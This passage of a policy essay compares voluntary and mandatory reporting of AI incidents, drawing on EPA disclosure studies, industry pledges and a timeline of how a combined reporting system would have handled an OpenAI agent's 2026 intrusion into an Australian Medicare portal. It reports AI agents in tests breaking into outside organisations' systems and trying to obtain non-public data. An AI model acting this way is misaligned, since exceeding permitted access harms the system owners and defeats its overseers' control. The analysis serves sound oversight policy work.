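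Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big field, small potatoes*, compared the violations that companies disclosed under the Audit Policy with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were usually minor, and more often concerned missing paperwork than emissions. In the 2004 version of the study, reporting and record-keeping failures made up over 90% of the disclosed violations. The EPA's rules partly explain this, since violations that caused serious harm do not qualify for leniency. Pfaff and Sanchirico also raise the possibility that companies disclosed small violations to distract inspectors from large ones.

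AI developers compare well on this point, since Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, which is much more serious than a missing form. One reason may be that no law or agency had yet established what penalty would follow such an admission. If so, developers could become more selective about what they disclose as penalties become clearer, and a safe harbour would matter more.

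### Can pledges do the job?

Toffel and Short explain that a voluntary act is a reason to trust a company only if a badly run company would lose too much by imitating it. Admitting a violation is fairly risky because it may lead to an inspection, but joining most voluntary programmes requires little. One EPA programme, Performance Track, gave its members flags, vehicle signs and draft press releases regardless of the results they eventually achieved. Toffel and Short cite a review which found that participants in such programmes did not improve their environmental performance more than other companies did.

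Signing AI pledges has mostly committed companies to little. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine others joined over the following year. Their promises included sharing information about risks with governments and each other, and publishing their models' capabilities and limitations, but they set no deadline for reporting an incident. The companies also said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering much the same issues came into force.

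*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the 16 companies that made these commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was about 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores may understate what companies do, especially on security, where they have good reasons to keep details private. But a promise that outsiders cannot check does little to reassure them. Despite its high score, OpenAI was late in warning Australia a year later.

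The leading developers have made a more specific promise to each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Future of Life Institute, members including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute could not establish how the agreement works in practice. The agreement was already in place when the faulty test environment at Irregular affected several members in 2026, yet OpenAI and Meta heard about their own cases from Irregular. It may have helped in ways that nobody has made public.

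The newest pledge is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026 (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, The Next Web, November 2026). Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The document sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

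A shared alert could be very useful. Anthropic's warning to Irregular, for example, led to the discovery of break-ins at other companies. But the pledge sets no deadline, so a signatory that sends an alert after 29 days has arguably kept its promise. The pledge also leaves out Google and Meta, two of the four developers whose models broke into real companies during Irregular's tests. Those four are the companies for which such an alert would have mattered most last summer. Pledges can help prepare for a law by getting companies to agree on what they ought to share, but they are a poor replacement for one.

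### Ways to combine the two routes

Most of the proposals for improving AI incident reporting keep voluntary disclosure and add duties where it fails. The nine-industry study similarly suggests mandatory reporting of severe harm and voluntary channels for the many smaller events from which people can learn.

A law could set a lower reporting threshold and ask for less information at first. Arnold and Llerena would make developers report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody is hurt. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or expose failures of safety and security. A company would first send a simple notice, then supply the details once it had dealt with the emergency or when officials asked. This would fix the main fault in SB 53, under which a developer may need the results of an investigation to know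 whether it has to report.

The main burden is the volume of notices, which depends heavily on the reporting threshold. Suppose an official needs two hours to assess each notice. One notice for each of the 100 or so organisations that OpenAI had notified by early October would take about 200 hours in total, or five weeks for one person. If developers also had to report 30,000 failed attempts and minor breaches of test rules, assessing those would take another 60,000 hours, or a year's work for about 30 people. Legislators would also have to decide how to count repeated failures, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem, because one faulty test environment could produce hundreds of notices about the same mistake.

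Near misses need a separate reporting channel because collecting lessons and assigning blame require opposite rules. This is why NASA, rather than the regulator, runs aviation's confidential reporting system. Near misses are also common and informative. In a hospital study cited in the nine-industry report, 82% of safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A channel for AI near misses would give outsiders some access to the many that developers seem to have on record.

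Companies may choose not to join a voluntary reporting channel. The US railway regulator set up a system similar to aviation's, also run by NASA, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers compete more fiercely than airlines do over the kind of information a report might reveal, and they have almost no trade unions, which help run some of aviation's other programmes. Congress or a state could require frontier developers to let their staff and contractors use the channel, while leaving each person free to decide what to report.

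A safe harbour would address the fear of penalties, and the evidence favours a limited one. *Allowing companies limited privilege for self-reporting emissions reduces pollution* (2013), a research summary from the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship, describes a study of manufacturers in which reduced penalties for self-reporting lowered pollution, while full immunity generally raised it. With full immunity, a company can pollute, report it and pay no penalty. An AI version could follow the EPA's conditions by reducing the penalty for a developer that reports promptly and fixes the cause, and by excluding repeat incidents and serious harm. Some companies would still receive lighter penalties than their victims might like. The safe harbour should not limit victims' right to compensation, since they did not agree to the reduced penalties.

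If reports were confidential and only summaries were public, developers could tell an agency things they could not safely publish. Arnold and Llerena accept that companies need firm protection for trade secrets, but they also want officials to be able to warn the public and other vulnerable companies. They suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. This would make the reports less specific, a problem that SB 53's anonymised annual summaries will also have.

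Sharing between governments is easier because it doesn't require publication. Under Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act, the Commission and member states can exchange confidential information with other countries that have signed suitable agreements. Arnold and Llerena point out that US authorities could learn about American developers' incidents this way. They criticise some state laws for restricting what agencies can pass on from companies' assessments of their internal models, since the federal government is usually responsible for acting on national security threats.

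Regular reports on unreleased models would reduce the law's dependence on individual incidents. Every three months, a developer could describe what its most capable internal models can do, where it uses them and what has gone wrong. California's quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments already provide some of this information. METR has argued that a fixed schedule saves time and removes the temptation to rush an assessment before a launch. But developers could repeat the same paragraphs each quarter, so the law would need to set minimum contents. Routine reports are also too slow for emergencies.

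Finally, an agency needs the power to investigate. Without it, the developer decides which records outsiders see, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood. After the July intrusion, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that OpenAI's first statement did not answer, such as how hard the test environment was to escape and what instructions the agents had. No standard form could include all of these questions in advance, but an investigator could ask them once the basic facts were known.

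This power is expensive to use well, because the agency must hire people who can interpret the logs or pay outside experts to do it. Staff will also speak more carefully to someone who can fine their employer, which is another reason to keep the near-miss channel outside the agency. California's "trust but verify" approach currently relies much more on trust than on verification, and the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, co-written by Ziosi, recommends that the state strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems.

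### The Australian case under a combined system

OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare statistics portal is a good test for such a system because its dates are known. Suppose the following rules had applied in June 2026:

- A developer must act when it establishes that its model has obtained non-public data from an outside system, or altered one, without permission.
- Within 72 hours it sends a short notice to the system's owner and to a national authority.
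- Within 30 days of that notice it files a full report and publishes a brief statement, which need not name the owner.
- Prompt reporting reduces any penalty, and the authority can demand the developer's records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August, so the 72 hours would have ended on 15 August at the latest.

| Step | What happened in 2026 | Under the combined system |
|---|---|---|
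| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 19 June |
| OpenAI has documented the case | By 12 August | By 12 August |
| OpenAI warns Services Australia | 10 September | By 15 August |
| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | About 20 August, if it worked at the same speed |
| The public learns of the intrusion | 24 September | By 14 September |

Services Australia would have received its warning 26 days earlier. The public would have found out only ten days earlier, and might not have learned which agency was involved. Those limits seem reasonable because they would have given the agency time to repair its portal. The second notice would also have helped, because the Australian Signals Directorate apparently did not hear about the intrusion until five days after OpenAI's email. An authority that had received its own copy on 15 August could have alerted the directorate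 directly.

The system would have needed either an Australian law that applied to a Californian company or a Californian law that protected foreign victims. A notice to Cal OES alone would not have reached the Australian government. The rules would also have required OpenAI to write to the agency before it had all the facts, but the company has since said it should have done that anyway.

The agent's failed attempt to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare would not have triggered the duty. It would belong in the near-miss channel, and the institute would have heard about it only if those running the channel passed on a warning. Lowering the threshold to include failed attempts, as some people will want, would produce many more notices, most of them probably about nothing the recipient could fix.

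Only better monitoring, not a reporting deadline, could have shortened the first 54 days of the delay, when OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. If OpenAI had noticed the access on the day it happened, the same 72-hour rule would have required a warning by 22 June, 80 days before the actual email. A requirement to monitor tests with internet access would therefore have had a larger effect in this case than the reporting deadline, provided the monitor could distinguish an intrusion from an agent's ordinary research on medical spending.
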